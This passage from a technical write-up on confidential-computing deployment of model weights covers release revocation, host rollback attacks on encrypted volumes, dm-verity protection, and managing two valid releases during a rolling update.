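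An attacker can defeat revocation by blocking the latest revocation list, because a client that continues without it still accepts the bad version. If the attacker blocks a freshness witness, the client refuses to connect. Expiry is therefore the safer default, and revocation is useful for urgent cases within the seven days.

For encrypted weights, the owner can also remove the old release from the key server's policy. A CVM running that release may still boot and produce a genuine report, but it can no longer get the key to its weights. Tinfoil tells operators who deliberately roll back to an older release to authorise it on their key server first. Removing a release doesn't affect CVMs already running it, because they already have the key.

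### Writable encrypted volumes

Rollback is easier on a writable disk because the host doesn't need to boot an old CVM. Tinfoil's *persistent storage* suggests encrypted volumes, another beta feature, for large working sets such as fine-tuning checkpoints. The customer holds the key, and the CVM can write to the volume. Tinfoil acknowledges that the host can restore an older copy of all or part of the disk.

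Suppose a company fine-tunes a model every night, saves it to such a volume, and serves the newest checkpoint from there. On Friday, the host replaces the disk with a copy from Tuesday. The key is still correct and the integrity checks pass, so the server loads Tuesday's model. The attestation report doesn't change, because the measurement doesn't cover the volume's contents. The host could also restore only some sectors. If the file layout hasn't changed, the server may then load a mix of Tuesday's and Friday's weights without an error, since the tensors have the same names and shapes.

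The integrity check shows that someone with the key wrote the data, but not when. Gramine, a framework for running applications in protected environments, has the same limitation. It detects if someone tampers with its encrypted files or swaps their paths, but after a program closes a file, the host can replace it with an older authentic version.

*Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) adds rollback protection for writable disks through the device mapper, so applications don't need to change. A simpler solution for finished weights is for the company to train on the writable volume, pack the chosen checkpoint with Modelwrap and serve it from a dm-verity volume. Restoring an old copy of that volume makes reads fail unless the host also boots the old release.

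When an operator rolls back to an older release, a dm-verity weight volume reverts with it, because the old configuration contains the root hash for that release's weights. A writable volume keeps its current contents.

### A rolling deployment with two valid root hashes

An operator with several machines usually updates them a few at a time, so two root hashes are correct for a while. Suppose the company has four single-GPU machines that its clients connect to directly. It updates one machine on Monday and the others on Tuesday, then waits a day in case it has to restore the old weights.

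| Time | Machines on v1.2.3 | Machines on v1.2.4 | What clients should accept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday 09:00, the company publishes v1.2.4 | 4 | 0 | Both |
| Monday 10:00, the first machine switches | 3 | 1 | Both |
| Tuesday 10:00, the others switch | 0 | 4 | Both |
| Wednesday 10:00, the waiting period ends | 0 | 4 | Only v1.2.4 |

Clients have to accept v1.2.4 before the first machine switches, or about a quarter of their connections will fail. A client that specifies only the repository accepts both releases automatically, as long as both have current witnesses. A client that pins a tag or digest has to list both releases for these two days and try them in turn, because each Tinfoil reference specifies only one release. If the weights are private, the key server also has to authorise both releases.

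The company should announce in advance when clients should stop accepting v1.2.3, and clients should apply that date by their own clocks. Otherwise, temporary permission can easily become permanent. In this example, two days are enough. If the last witness for v1.2.3 dates from Wednesday at 10:00, a client that relies on the default age limit will accept that release until 10:00 the following Wednesday, which gives a hostile host another week to serve the old weights. A client can prevent this by pinning v1.2.4 as soon as the waiting period ends.

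If the company is replacing v1.2.3 because it is dangerous, clients should reject it immediately, even if some requests fail until enough machines have switched.

This schedule doesn't work for a client that accepts only the latest release. By default, Tinfoil marks a release as the latest on GitHub once it is running and serving production traffic. In the example, this would happen on Monday, and the client would reject the other three machines for a day. The company can delay this with `--mark-latest=false`, but then the client rejects the first updated machine instead. The router in front of Tinfoil's own inference service uses a latest-release rule, so it accepts only one version of each model at a time, apart from the delay before its next periodic check. Its operator needs enough updated machines ready before the latest release changes.

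During the overlap, the same prompt can go to either of two models, and one conversation can move between them. This may not matter after a tokenizer fix, but it can spoil a benchmark. A client that needs consistent results should pin one release for the whole run, or at least record which release answered each request. If the company goes back to v1.2.3, the client can also use those records to find the answers that came from the faulty version.
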